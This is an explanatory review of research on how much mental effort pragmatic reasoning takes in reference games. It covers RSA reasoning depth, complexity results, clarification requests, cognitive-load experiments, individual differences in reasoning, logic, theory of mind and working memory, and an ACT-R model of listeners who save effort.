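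The level-2 listener also checks the two remaining objects for each of the words "circle" and "triangle". She finds that only "triangle" would have been unambiguous, so she picks the red circle after at most thirteen checks.

By this count, the step from literal listening to level 1 adds six checks and the step to level 2 adds only four. Duff and colleagues' simulation, which allows for eye movements and memory retrieval, shows a similar pattern. The literal strategy takes about 1.0 seconds, the level-1 strategy 3.5 and the level-2 strategy 4.0.

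### More levels or more alternatives

A listener with a good memory could fill in a grid once, showing which of the four messages fit which of the three objects. That takes 12 checks. In the RSA model, she would then reach each level by rescaling the numbers in the grid from the level before, so a further level takes another 12 small calculations and ten levels take 120. A listener who kept no intermediate results would have to work out the lower levels again each time she needed them, and each added pair of speaker and listener could multiply the work by 12.

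Adding alternatives also increases the computation, and can do so much faster than adding levels. Suppose the speaker may mention any combination of an object's features instead of just one. Ten features give her 1,023 possible descriptions, and twenty give her more than a million. With twenty features and three objects, the grid has over three million cells, which makes filling it in impractical for a listener even at level 1. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) simulates language learners with a small vocabulary, and notes that reasoning about all possible utterances is intractable with larger ones.

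Real listeners must therefore leave out most alternatives, whatever their level. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) propose that a person's sophistication separately limits how deeply she can nest one mind in another and how many branches she can consider at each depth. They define the gain from a further level as the expected increase in her confidence that she has made sense of the other person's behaviour. On their account, going deeper is no longer worthwhile once that gain falls below a threshold set by the mental effort involved. They do not measure the gain or the effort in people.

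### Is the problem solvable at all?

With enough possibilities, even a shallow reasoner may face a problem that no method can solve quickly. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011), in *Intentional communication*, proved a result of this kind for a general model of communication. In the model, the receiver sees a series of actions and works out which combination of messages the sender most probably wanted to convey. The sender plans actions that will lead the receiver to the right combination and also achieve the sender's practical goals. For example, a driver at night might signal to another driver that the other car's lights are off, while trying to drive safely and stay on route.

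Both tasks are NP-hard, so a fast general method for either would also provide a fast method for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. A method is "fast" here if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Accepting a roughly right answer does not generally help, because many NP-hard problems are also hard to approximate.

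The tasks in Van Rooij and colleagues' models are hard because there are so many possible combinations of goals. Ten goals that a sender may or may not have already give 1,024 combinations. The difficulty does not come from deeply nested reasoning, since the models leave out endless mutual reasoning and the sender only has to predict how a receiver will interpret her.

They then looked for conditions that make the tasks manageable. A receiver can work quickly if the sender has few practical goals and either few things to convey or a signal with one clearly most probable meaning. A clear signal is not enough by itself, because to judge how probable a meaning is, the receiver has to consider everything else the sender might be trying to do, and the combinations multiply again. The sender's task is manageable under the same conditions if she also has only a short series of actions to plan.

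These proofs concern what happens as problems grow, so they do not imply that anyone should struggle with three shapes and four messages. They also do not show that people solve hard problems by some unknown means. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that their general model covers situations people could not handle, and that the restrictions may explain why everyday communication is quick. If so, mental effort should rise steeply with the number of goals. They suggest testing this prediction but did not do so themselves.

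### Asking instead of working it out

A baker who is unsure which apple pie the customer wants can ask. Linguists call this other-initiated repair, because the listener signals the problem and the speaker fixes it. In *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020) used simulations and an analysis of computational complexity to compare repair with mutual reasoning. Simulated pairs with a simple way of asking for clarification needed less computation than pairs who reasoned about each other, but had longer conversations. How much repair reduced computation depended heavily on how it worked.

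In the complex trial, if the speaker is at level 1 with α = 4, a level-2 listener who hears "red" and picks the red circle is wrong about 11% of the time. She should ask a question only if a mistake would be at least nine or ten times as bad as asking. A literal listener would be wrong half the time, so she should ask as soon as a mistake would be more than twice as bad as asking. Asking and reasoning can therefore partly replace each other, and a listener who reasons less deeply should ask more often. Simulations in *The treachery of words*, a student thesis, fit this. Pragmatic reasoning accounted for much of the pairs' success, and asking helped most when the message was still very ambiguous to the listener.

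Since reference games normally rule this option out, a listener who guesses there might have done perfectly well across a counter.

### How long people take

Duff and colleagues timed 149 people in a 36-trial version of the shapes game, in which listeners learned after each trial whether they had been right. The median times for correct answers were:

| Trial | Median time for a correct answer | Correct answers |
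|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.13 s | 69.7% |
| Complex | 3.67 s | 59.0% |

The median was 1.71 seconds on trials where the message fitted only one object, so going beyond the literal meaning took people well over a second. The additional half-second on complex trials looks like the time that level 2 reasoning adds. It is close to the simulated difference, but it did not pass the threshold that Duff and colleagues had set for a notable effect.

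Even a clear difference in response times would be hard to interpret, because many correct answers were probably lucky guesses. If people who reason always find the target and everyone else guesses between the two objects that fit, about 43% of the correct answers on simple trials were guesses, and about 70% on complex ones. The median response time on complex trials would then mostly reflect how long people take to give up and guess. In the simulation, quick guesses made correct answers on complex trials faster, on average, than those on simple trials.

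People also got faster with practice. The median time for a correct answer on a complex trial fell from 5.15 seconds in the first quarter of the experiment to 3.09 seconds in the last. Accuracy rose slightly, from 55.8% to 59.2%, so people did not speed up simply by being careless. But they got faster on the other trials too, and some of the speedup must come from knowing where to look and click.

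### Drawing inferences with a second task

If an inference takes mental effort, people should draw it less often when they are busy with something else. De Neys and Schaeken (2007), in *When People Are More Logical Under Cognitive Load*, tested this with sentences such as "Some oaks are trees". The sentence is literally true, but someone who takes "some" to mean "not all" will call it false. Participants judged these sentences while holding a complex pattern of dots in memory. Under this load, they more often took the sentences literally and called them true.

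The result bears on a dispute between two theories. According to one, associated with the linguist Stephen Levinson, listeners draw the inference from "some" automatically and need effort only to cancel it, so a memory load should lead to more pragmatic answers. According to relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson developed, drawing the inference takes effort, so a load should lead to fewer. De Neys and Schaeken's participants gave fewer pragmatic answers under load, as relevance theory predicts.

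In 2013, Marty, Chemla and Spector repeated the finding for "some" but found the opposite for numbers. People were more likely to understand a number as exact under a heavier load, and preferred "at least" under a lighter one. This would make sense if "three" means "exactly three" without any inference, but linguists disagree about whether it does.

Other researchers asked whether "some" is typical of the words that invite such inferences. Van Tiel, Marty and colleagues (2019), in *Scalar inferences and cognitive load*, tested a wider range of words in two experiments, one with grid patterns to memorise and one with time pressure. *Scales and scalarity* compared seven words, including "some", "might", "low" and "scarce". One explanation from this work is that the extra effort goes into processing negative information. "Some" suggests the negative "not all", whereas "the battery is low" suggests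 something positive, that some charge is left. If this explanation is right, the dots interfered with processing a "not", and the experiment with oaks provides little evidence about how much effort it takes to reason about speakers.

The inferences in a reference game depend on the particular situation, unlike the inference from "some". They are more like the inferences listeners draw when a speaker mentions something too obvious to need saying. If someone says that Mary paid the cashier, a listener may infer that Mary doesn't usually pay. *Processing particularized pragmatic inferences under load* introduced a test of such inferences in which participants also had to track moving dots. Three further experiments, published in 2023, used one non-linguistic and two linguistic second tasks, and the strength of the inferences hardly changed. The second tasks may have been too easy to interfere,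 but the result doesn't support the idea that all context-dependent inference is laborious.

People do seem to get worse at taking another person's perspective when they are under mental load. Lin, Keysar and Epley (2010) found that a demanding second task made listeners worse at using what they knew about the speaker to interpret instructions. This fits a common view that people start from their own perspective and adjust it towards the other person's only as far as their mental resources allow.

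None of these experiments measures the cost of level 2 specifically. A level-1 listener can already get from "some" to "not all", because a speaker who picks true words at random says "some" less often when "all" is also true. At most, the effect of the dots shows a cost for going beyond the literal meaning. (Whether people with better working memory reason more deeply is a separate matter, which comes up in the next section.)

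### What a further level gains

The benefit of a further level depends on the partner. For the complex display, the RSA equations give the success rates below. These rates assume that the speaker means each of the three objects equally often, and that the listener always picks the object she thinks is most likely and guesses when two are tied.

| Speaker | Listener | Success with α = 1 | Success with α = 4 |
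|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 58% | 58% |
| Level 1 | Literal | 61% | 66% |
| Level 1 | Level 1 | 69% | 74% |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | 72% | 81% |
| Level 3 | Level 2 | 79% | 99% |

A listener who moves from level 1 to level 2 gains three percentage points with a noisy speaker and seven with a more careful one. The largest improvement comes when a careful speaker also reasons more deeply and begins to reserve "red" for the red circle. The listener gains nothing by going to level 4, because she would make the same choices as at level 2.

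When most speakers are at level 1, as they were in the experiments, a listener who stops at level 1 loses little, and loses nothing on simple trials.

### Can more depth make communication worse?

Many researchers assumed that each further round of reasoning in the RSA model improves communication, or at least never harms it. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* proves that this is not guaranteed. What does improve from step to step, or at least never gets worse, is a combination of two quantities:

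$$\mathcal{G}_\alpha = H_S + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log L(o \mid m) - C(m)\big]$$

The first term, $H_S$, is the entropy of the speaker's choices. It measures how unpredictable her message is to someone who knows which object she means. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy interpret high entropy as low effort, because picking a message at random takes no care, unlike picking exactly the right one. The second term contains the expected utility, which is high when the listener gives the speaker's object a high probability and the message is easy to produce. The choice sharpness α determines how much weight utility gets relative to the effort of choosing a message.

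The listener's choices do not affect the entropy term, so reasoning one step further can only raise the utility or leave it unchanged. A further step by the speaker can lower the utility, because the speaker may accept worse communication in order to choose less carefully.

Suppose there are two colour patches, a bluish green and a greenish blue, and the only messages are "green" and "blue". Either word could describe either patch, but the literal listener gives the better-fitting patch a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In this symmetrical case, each round of speaker and listener raises the odds to the power of α. With α = 1, the odds stay at 9. With α = 2, they rise to 81 and then to 6,561, and misunderstandings practically disappear. With α = 0.5, they fall to 3 and then to about 1.7. This happens because the speaker is less consistent than the words allow, the listener takes this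 into account and becomes less certain, and the next speaker then has less reason to be consistent.

In *Emergence of Pragmatic Reasoning from Least-Effort Optimization*, Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy give an example with three objects in which further levels of reasoning raise utility at α = 2 but lower it at α of about 0.955. They suspect that nobody had noticed such cases because earlier simulations usually began with speakers who chose almost at random. If the first speaker chooses among the true messages with equal probability, further levels cannot reduce utility.

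The "effort" in this analysis measures how precisely the speaker chooses her words, not how hard she thinks. The equation includes no penalty for additional levels of reasoning, even a tenth. The analysis therefore can't show that people stop early to save mental work, only that a population of careless speakers would gain little from reasoning further.

*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* also compares the model with human listeners from an earlier experiment, which used a display built like the complex trial. The RSA model's fit improved over the first few rounds and then got worse. The best match, a correlation of 0.98, was at one round (the level-2 listener) with α = 0.9. But a variant in which speakers also favour messages they often use reached a correlation of 0.97 at five rounds (level 10) with α = 1.2. As with the trade-offs described earlier, a good fit at a certain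 depth doesn't establish that people reason to that depth.

### Remembering the answer

People might avoid most of this effort by not working out familiar inferences again. The baker has heard "apple pie" hundreds of times and may know what it means in her shop without having to reason about it. Computer scientists call this amortisation, because the work done while learning is spread over many later uses. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (2020) presents amortisation as a plausible account of how speakers with limited resources could produce informative descriptions without comparing alternatives each time.

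A network trained to imitate a speaker that reasons about its listener does not automatically perform as well. *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016) trained a small neural network to imitate such a speaker's descriptions, and the network's own descriptions were clearly worse. One possible reason is that most of the training examples were easy, so the network rarely saw a case in which the reasoning mattered. People could have the same difficulty with rare situations, though a simple network from 2016 is weak evidence about human learning.

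Most of the Hanabi players described earlier had probably learned their conventions in advance, so they are much better evidence than the shapes game that people can store such inferences. The shapes game gives people far less to remember, and it is a poor guide to how quickly a practised listener interprets a familiar phrase.

The memory-load experiments fit the proposal less well. "Some" is among the most frequent of these words, so if people store any implicature, they should store "not all", and a second task should barely affect it. Yet the second task did impair this inference. Listeners can hardly have stored the inference needed to understand the remark about Mary and the cashier, but they still made it under load. The explanation based on negation would account for one of these two results. Until someone tests frequent and rare inferences with the same second task, the claim that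 storage reduces the effort of everyday inference remains plausible but largely untested.

### Letting shared goals do the work

Some researchers think that listeners seldom need to reason about the speaker's mind. *What drives successful verbal communication?* (2013) describes the view that two people in conversation automatically come to represent things in the same way, or that the many cues in their interaction are enough to establish what each person means.

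In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021) worked out a related idea in which the partners plan as a team. If someone at a table cries "the glass!", the person next to a glass that is about to fall moves it. She doesn't need to compare "the glass" with everything else the speaker might have said, because only one interpretation gives her something useful to do.

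In their simulation, two players moved around a grid with up to nine items, and only one of them knew which item was the target. That player could fetch it, name its shape or colour, or give up. Reaching the target earned both players 8 points, and every step lost them 1. In the team-planning model, a player asks for help only when her partner would lose fewer points reaching the item than she would, which rules out many items that fit the word.

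With nine items, this model earned 71.5% of what a pair with perfect information would have earned. An RSA speaker and listener earned 3.7%, mostly because the speaker calculated that her message was too ambiguous to be worth sending. A model that divided up the items by distance but chose its words without considering the listener earned 19.4%. These figures cover only rounds in which communicating was the best option. The RSA listener also could not take distance into account, so the comparison shows the value of information about distance more than a flaw in reasoning about alternatives.

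Even toddlers use information of this kind. Stacy and colleagues cite an experiment in which an adult asked a child for one of two identical objects. Both were equally far from the child, but one was close to the adult. Children fetched the one farther from the adult more often when the adult's hands were free, presumably because she could then have picked up the nearer one herself.

That inference still depends on what the adult could have done instead, so people with shared goals still have to reason about each other, but shallow reasoning can be enough. The team-planning model outperformed its rivals at its shallowest level, although deeper reasoning improved it further. In a reference game every object is one click away, so the listener can't use differences in effort to work out which one the speaker means.

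## Which abilities go with deeper reasoning?

Some listeners find the target on nearly every complex trial while others guess throughout, and several studies have examined whether more general abilities explain the difference. Logical reasoning could help a listener work out what each alternative message would have achieved. Theory of mind could lead her to consider the speaker's choice at all. She might also need working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, because complex trials require comparing several objects and messages.

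### How the tests work

*Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* measured each ability with two tests.

The first test of logical reasoning was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people see a pattern with a piece missing and pick the piece that completes it. The second was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, people have to say what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The tempting answer is first, but the runner is now second.

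People took two tests of theory of mind. In the Short Story Task, they read Ernest Hemingway's "The End of Something" and answered questions about the characters' thoughts and feelings, such as why Marjorie takes the boat and leaves. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, they looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose one of four words to describe each person's emotion.

Both working memory tests were span tasks. In Operation Span, people check sums such as (4 + 3) × 2 = 14 and see a letter after each one. After three to seven sums, they type the letters in order. In Backward Digit Span, they see a series of digits and type it in reverse.

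People who have seen a reflection test question before may remember the answer, so Mayn and Demberg scored only unfamiliar questions and excluded anyone who knew three or more of the six. Researchers also disagree about whether the test measures a habit of questioning first impressions or mostly intelligence.

The theory of mind tests are weaker measures. Scores on the Eyes test depend strongly on vocabulary, and may reflect skill at recognising emotions more than reasoning about beliefs. In a review of the test, 58% of the estimates of internal consistency (how well its items agree with one another) were below 0.70, the customary minimum. Published estimates for the Short Story Task's questions about mental states run from 0.54 to 0.63. Neither test measures how many levels of thoughts about other people's thoughts a person can follow.

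### The pilot

Mayn and Demberg (2022), in *Individual Differences in a Pragmatic Reference Game*, first looked for links between people's abilities and the depth of their reasoning in two small experiments with Franke and Degen's original monsters and robots. The first had complete results for 47 people and the second for 68.

In both experiments, people who did better on the reflection test chose the target more often. The odds of choosing the target were about 3.9 times as high at the top of the reflection scale as at the bottom in the first experiment, and about 2.8 times as high in the second. These figures are very uncertain because so few people took part, and the first could plausibly be anything from 1.3 to 12. Still, people in the first experiment took the reflection test about five weeks after the game, so the link can't just come from some of them being more alert on a single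 day.

Raven's scores had a clear effect only in the second experiment, where people who did well on both kinds of trial solved an average of 6.9 of the ten puzzles, compared with 5.1 for those who did well only on simple trials. This difference may not be purely between level 2 and level 1 reasoners, because the pictures inflated scores on simple trials, so the second group may have included many literal listeners.

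Operation Span had no effect, but the average score was above 90%, which left little variation for it to explain. Neither experiment tested theory of mind directly. Mayn and Demberg instead used the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire in which people rate their own social habits and skills. It also had no effect.

### The larger study

The 2026 study addressed most of these problems. It used the coloured shapes and a harder version of Operation Span, and people took the theory of mind tests a week after the game. Of the 254 listeners in the main analysis, 167 had usable results on all six tests.

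Mayn and Demberg combined the six results into three scores, using a method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The tests paired up as expected, but the correlations within pairs were modest (0.36 for logical reasoning, 0.30 for working memory and 0.28 for theory of mind).

The table gives the change in the log-odds of choosing the target for each standard deviation of an ability, with 95% intervals in brackets.

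| Ability | Complex trials | Additional effect on simple trials |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.38) | 0.45 (0.13 to 0.78) |
| Theory of mind | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42) | 0.16 (−0.16 to 0.48) |
| Working memory | 0.06 (−0.10 to 0.22) | 0.24 (−0.07 to 0.56) |

Strictly speaking, the first column shows effects on complex trials, which are the baseline in Mayn and Demberg's model, although they present these as overall effects. The effect on simple trials is the sum of the two columns.

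On average, listeners found the target on 62% of complex trials. The model predicts that a listener at that level would reach about 67% with logical reasoning one standard deviation better, or about 68% with the same improvement in theory of mind. Either gain is less than one extra target in twelve trials, but the two effects add up. A listener one standard deviation below average on both abilities would do no better than guessing between the two plausible objects, while a listener one standard deviation above average on both would find the target about 72% of the time.

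Logical reasoning makes more difference on simple trials than on complex ones. A listener who picks the target on 72% of simple trials would pick it on about 83% with a reasoning score one standard deviation higher. Mayn and Demberg suggest that complex trials are too hard for some people even if they reason well. People also differ more from one another on simple trials, so there is more variation for any test to predict. All three estimates in the second column are positive.

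### How much the tests leave unexplained

Individual listeners vary widely around these predictions. The strongest correlation between any test and a score in the game was 0.33, between Raven's and simple trials, so Raven's accounts for 11% of the variation in those scores (0.33 squared). For complex trials, Raven's was the only test with a significant correlation, 0.21, which accounts for about 4%. Some of the remaining variation comes from lucky and unlucky guesses, but a rough correction for them raises the two figures only to 13% and 7%. The six tests together must explain somewhat more than Raven's alone, but most of the difference between listeners remains unexplained.

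The tests also do little to explain what separates level 2 from level 1. When Mayn and Demberg used the three classes instead of the raw scores, an increase of one standard deviation in logical reasoning multiplied the odds of being in a higher class by about 1.8, and the same increase in theory of mind multiplied them by about 1.5. In their plot, logical reasoning seemed to set level 0 apart from the other two classes, and theory of mind seemed to set level 2 apart, but a statistical test gave no evidence for either pattern.

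Mayn and Demberg take the effect of theory of mind as a sign that people in the game think about the speaker. The link is impressive because reading a short story and looking at photographs of eyes are so unlike choosing between shapes. But both tests may also draw on verbal ability. The Eyes test depends on knowing the words for emotions, and two of three studies found that people with higher verbal intelligence did better on the Short Story Task. Mayn and Demberg did not measure vocabulary, because the game uses pictures instead of words. However, the instructions were written, so people who read carefully might do better at both the game and the story.

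The study found no clear effect of working memory, but it doesn't rule one out. The interval for complex trials reaches 0.22, the same as the estimate for logical reasoning, and Backward Digit Span did correlate with performance on simple trials (0.19). Mayn and Demberg also left the other two abilities out of the model, in case memory was helping people through them, and still found no clear effect.

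### The same abilities and other inferences

If these abilities support pragmatic inference in general, they should also predict how people understand "some". Heyman and Schaeken (2015), in *Some Differences in Some*, asked students whether 20 sentences such as "Some oaks are trees" were true. Of the 302 students analysed in the second experiment, 71% were in a group that consistently called the sentences false, 18% in one that consistently called them true, and 12% in one that switched between the two. The students also completed the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, Operation Span and a three-question reflection test.

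Yang, Minai and Fiorentino (2018), in *Context-Sensitivity and Individual Differences in the Derivation of Scalar Implicature*, tested how people interpret "some" in conversation. In one story, a character cuts all four steaks and then says "I cut some steaks". This reply is misleading if the question was "Have you cut all the steaks?" but reasonable if it was "Have you cut any steaks?" The 64 participants rated how well the reply matched what had happened, and Yang and colleagues looked at how much each person's ratings depended on the question. They measured cognitive resources by adding together scores for working memory, attention and keeping track of context.

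In an experiment by Antoniou, Cummins and Katsos (2016), people saw five cards, all with hearts on them, and judged whether there were hearts on "some of the cards".

Mayn and Demberg summarise two further studies. Fairchild and Papafragou (2021) tested how people understand "some", metaphors and indirect requests, such as a guest saying "It's cold in here" to get the host to close the window. Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023) studied atypicality inferences, like the one about Mary and the cashier.

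The next table shows which abilities predicted the inferences in each study. A dash means that there is no comparable result.

| Inference | Study | Logical reasoning | Theory of mind or social skill | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference game | Mayn and Demberg | Yes | Yes | No clear effect |
| "Some", single sentences | Heyman and Schaeken | No | No (questionnaire) | No |
| "Some", with cards | Antoniou and colleagues | No (non-verbal IQ) | No (questionnaire) | Yes |
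| "Some", effect of the question | Yang and colleagues | – | Yes (questionnaire) | Yes, as part of a combined score |
| "Some", requests and metaphors | Fairchild and Papafragou | – | Yes | Only if theory of mind is left out |
| Atypicality | Ryzhova and colleagues | Yes | – | No |

No ability predicts every kind of inference. The findings probably conflict partly because tasks differ in what counts as a pragmatic answer. In the reference game, a listener who ignores the speaker's alternatives loses points. But a student can notice that "all" would have been better in "Some oaks are trees" and still accept the sentence because it is literally true. *Pragmatic tolerance* distinguishes being sensitive to how informative a sentence is from drawing the implicature, and discusses why people may let an odd sentence pass. Heyman and Schaeken's data weakly suggest that students with higher reflection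 scores stuck more consistently to one reading, whichever it was. That would make sense if the reflection test predicts how carefully people apply a reading rather than which one they prefer.

Familiarity may matter too. Mayn and Demberg suggest that people need logical reasoning for new situations but rely on stored interpretations for familiar expressions. Logical reasoning predicted performance in the reference game and atypicality inferences, but not the interpretation of "some", which fits this suggestion well. They propose testing whether logical reasoning helps more with new metaphors than with conventional ones.

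The results for theory of mind are harder to compare, because a questionnaire about social habits does not test how well someone understands other minds. Some inferences may also require more theory of mind than others. *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind* describes Dan Sperber's distinction between three kinds of listener. The first takes whatever meaning is relevant to themselves, which requires no theory of mind, the second considers what the speaker knows, and the third considers what the speaker intended them to think. Theory of mind need not predict success on a task that can be solved in the first way. Gabbatore, Hilviu and colleagues (2025) found that the general ability to draw inferences predicted pragmatic performance, but theory of mind did not predict it for any of the communicative acts they tested.

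### Why memory load can matter when memory span does not

The results for working memory seem to contradict the experiment in which people took "some" literally more often while remembering a pattern of dots. If a memory load reduces pragmatic answers, people with a small memory span should give fewer of them even without a load.

Heyman and Schaeken resolve this by suggesting that the inference takes some memory, but so little that nearly everyone has enough. Suppose it takes two units, and people's capacities run from three units to seven. Everyone can then draw the inference, so memory span doesn't predict who will. If remembering the dots takes up another two units, a person with three has only one left and falls back on the literal meaning, while a person with seven still has enough for the inference. Dieussaert and colleagues found this pattern. A more complex set of dots led people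 with a low memory span, but not others, to accept more sentences like "Some oaks are trees".

If this explanation is right, span should predict the inference when the task itself fills up people's memory. Yang and colleagues presented their story on a series of timed slides, so people had to remember the earlier scenes when they rated the reply. Antoniou and colleagues suspect that their many unambiguous filler trials also burdened memory. But in Heyman and Schaeken's experiment, the whole sentence stayed on the screen until people answered, and in the reference game, the objects and messages stayed visible throughout.

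This account fits the studies well, but it explains their results after the fact. Researchers could test it by hiding the list of messages in the reference game, so that listeners have to remember what the speaker could have sent. If the account is right, span should then begin to predict who finds the target on complex trials.

### Is depth a stable trait?

A level-2 listener in the shapes game may or may not be good at picking up subtle meanings in other people's remarks. Mayn and Demberg asked in 2022 whether such a listener would also be good at detecting irony.

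Two tasks can draw on the same ability without people performing consistently across them. Suppose theory of mind correlated at 0.3 with performance on each of two tasks, which would be a strong result by the standards of these studies. If nothing else connected the tasks, they would correlate with each other at only 0.09, so performance on one would barely predict performance on the other.

Even with "some", people's answers depend heavily on the situation. Heyman and Schaeken's first and second experiments used the same 20 sentences and tested first-year psychology students at the same university, but 45% of students fell into the consistently pragmatic group in the first and 71% in the second. That gap is about five times what chance would typically produce. The students in the second experiment did the reflection test and the questionnaires first, which may have changed how they approached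 the sentences, though Heyman and Schaeken did not test this.

The choice of word has an even larger effect. *A Link Between Local Enrichment and Scalar Diversity* cites an experiment in which participants judged, for example, whether someone who called a student "intelligent" was implying that the student was not brilliant. The share of people who drew such inferences ranged from 4% to 100%, depending on the word. For words near either extreme, a person's general tendency to be pragmatic can't explain much about whether they draw the inference.

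Studies that gave the same people many different tasks found only limited consistency in their performance. Wilson and Bishop (2021) tested almost 400 children aged 7 to 13 and found that individual pragmatic tests had quite small correlations with each other. But the pragmatic tests taken together correlated strongly with grammar and vocabulary (an estimated 0.79), which is another reason to measure verbal ability before attributing differences in performance to theory of mind.

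*Three distinct components of pragmatic language use* (Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of adults. In it, 776 people each spent about eight hours on tasks, and the researchers found three groups of tasks on which the same people did well. The first group involves social conventions, which people need to understand irony and indirect requests. The second involves drawing conclusions about causes from knowledge of the world, and the third involves intonation. In an example of the third from MIT News' *When it comes to language, context matters*, someone says "I wanted blue and black socks" with the stress on "black", implying that the black ones were forgotten.

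The groups were similar in two separate samples of about 400 people. They seem to reflect the kind of information an inference uses, so someone who is good at understanding irony may be only average at interpreting the stress on a word. This is evidence against a single pragmatic ability, but weaker evidence about depth of reasoning, because an irony task does not separate level 1 from level 2 as simple and complex trials do.

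The analysis also hides one possible source of consistency across tasks, which is logical reasoning. *A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the researchers controlled for IQ before looking for groups. This was reasonable, because intelligence might otherwise have made unrelated tasks look alike. But logical reasoning is one of the two abilities that predicted success in the shapes game, and controlling for IQ would remove most of any consistency it produces. To find out how far depth of reasoning carries over between tasks, researchers would have to give the same people the reference game and other pragmatic tasks, then compare the results with and without that control.

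## Is shallow reasoning a lack of ability or a saving of effort?

A listener who guesses on complex trials may be unable to work them out, or she may be able to but see little point in trying so hard in a game about coloured shapes. The tests in the last section can't distinguish these explanations, because a person's score on a reasoning puzzle also depends on how hard she tries.

The second explanation treats listeners as resource-rational, meaning that they make the best use of limited time and mental effort. They start with the easiest way of interpreting a message and try a more demanding one when that fails. Mayn suggests that listeners may also be less willing to make the effort when they doubt the speaker's competence.

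If listeners are saving effort, they should reason more deeply with practice, as they discover that the literal meaning is often not enough to tell what the speaker means. They should also improve faster when someone tells them they are wrong, and do better when they care more about the answer. If they lack the ability, none of this should help much. But the two explanations can predict the same results, because feedback can teach people a method they didn't have, and people who are able to reason more deeply may fail to improve because they don't care enough.

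The earliest evidence did not favour the effort explanation. The bomb-squad story described earlier made the game more engaging, but listeners chose the target no more often. Practice as a listener didn't help either in *Speak before you listen* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021), in which 120 people played one block of trials as listeners and another as speakers. Those who listened first showed no reliable preference for the target on their first trials or over the whole block, although only six of their trials tested for it. Those who spoke first chose the target more often, starting from their first trials as listeners.

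Eighteen trials as a speaker are unlikely to have made anyone better at reasoning. Sikos and colleagues suggest that the trials taught people what it means to be informative in this game. If so, some listeners who seem to reason shallowly can reason about an informative speaker but haven't thought to, which is neither a lack of ability nor a decision to save effort.

### A listener who tries the cheapest strategy first

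Duff and colleagues built a working model of the effort explanation in ACT-R, a program that simulates thinking as a series of small steps, such as moving the eyes or recalling a fact, each taking a realistic amount of time. The simulated listener can use the literal, level-1 and level-2 strategies described earlier, which take about 1.0, 3.5 and 4.0 seconds.

Each strategy has a value that reflects how well it has worked and how long it took. The listener starts every trial with the literal strategy. If that fails, she picks the strategy with the highest value, with some random noise. A strategy succeeds if it singles out one object, whether or not it is the right one. After an attempt, the strategy's value changes by a rule that Duff, Mayn and Demberg, in *An ACT-R model of resource-rational performance in a pragmatic reference game* (2025), set out for the first version of the model:

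$$U_{\text{new}} = U_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,\big[(F - \delta) - U_{\text{old}}\big]$$

$U$ is the value and $\delta$ is the delay in seconds before the outcome. $F$ is the feedback the listener gives herself, which is 5 for a success and a negative number for a failure. Each attempt moves the value a fifth of the way towards $F - \delta$, so a slow strategy gains less from success and loses more from failure.

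The simulated listener saves effort because she underestimates its benefit. She initially values the literal strategy at 5, level 1 at −2.5 and level 2 at −5. If failure counts as −5, a value of −5 would be right for a strategy that always works but takes ten seconds, or one that works half the time and takes five. Level 2 actually works on every trial of this kind and takes four seconds, which would justify a value of about 1.

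The simulated listeners differ only in their response to failure (how heavily they penalize a strategy that hasn't worked) and their persistence (how long they keep trying on a single trial before they guess). All of them can carry out the level-2 strategy, so none of them reasons shallowly for lack of ability.

### One complex trial, step by step

Suppose the screen again shows a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle, and the message is "red". The literal strategy fails because two of the objects are red. Its value is still by far the highest, so the listener will probably select it again, remember that she has already tried it, and penalise it once more. This loop represents how hard it is to let go of an approach that usually works. Duff and colleagues adapted it from a model of how people solve Raven's puzzles.

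How long a listener stays in the loop depends on how heavily she penalizes a strategy that fails. If we ignore noise and delays, a listener with a penalty of 10 has to apply it four times before the literal strategy's value falls below level 1's, and one with a penalty of 5 has to apply it seven times. With a penalty of 1, the literal strategy's value approaches −1 and never falls to level 1's value of −2.5, so only noise can make her switch.

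Once she switches to level 1, it fails too, because each red object also fits another message. With a penalty of 5 and a delay of 3.5 seconds, the value of level 1 falls from −2.5 to −3.7. That is still above level 2's value of −5, so she may try the lower levels a few more times. When she tries level 2, it singles out the red circle, and this success raises its value to −3.8. She keeps the new values for later trials, so she tends to reach level 2 sooner.

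A listener may run out of time at any point, and she then guesses between the two red objects. A persistent listener gets more rounds before that happens, so a strong response to failure helps her more than it helps someone who soon gives up.

### How the simulation compares with real listeners

Duff and colleagues fitted a distribution of the two parameters to the choices of 228 listeners from Mayn and Demberg's larger study, then used it to simulate 228 listeners. The simulated listeners found the target on 82% of simple trials and 60% of complex ones. Listeners in the full study averaged 72% and 62%.

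The simulation also predicted learning. Accuracy on complex trials rose from 51% in the first quarter of the game to 68% in the last, close to the improvement in the real data. On simple trials it rose from 71% to 88%, whereas real listeners stayed at about 70%. The model cannot easily produce listeners who interpret every message literally throughout the game, because even those with the weakest response to failure and the least persistence eventually move on from literal interpretation. Yet about a third of Mayn and Demberg's listeners scored like literal ones. Duff and colleagues suggest that some people engaged with the task far less than the model assumes, but people who never worked out what else to try would produce the same results.

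They compared the model with the alternatives by estimating how well each would predict answers it had not been fitted to. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to those answers, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Model | Score on the earlier data |
|---|---|
| ACT-R, both parameters vary | −4184 |
| ACT-R, only persistence varies | −4566 |
| Three RSA types | −4568 |
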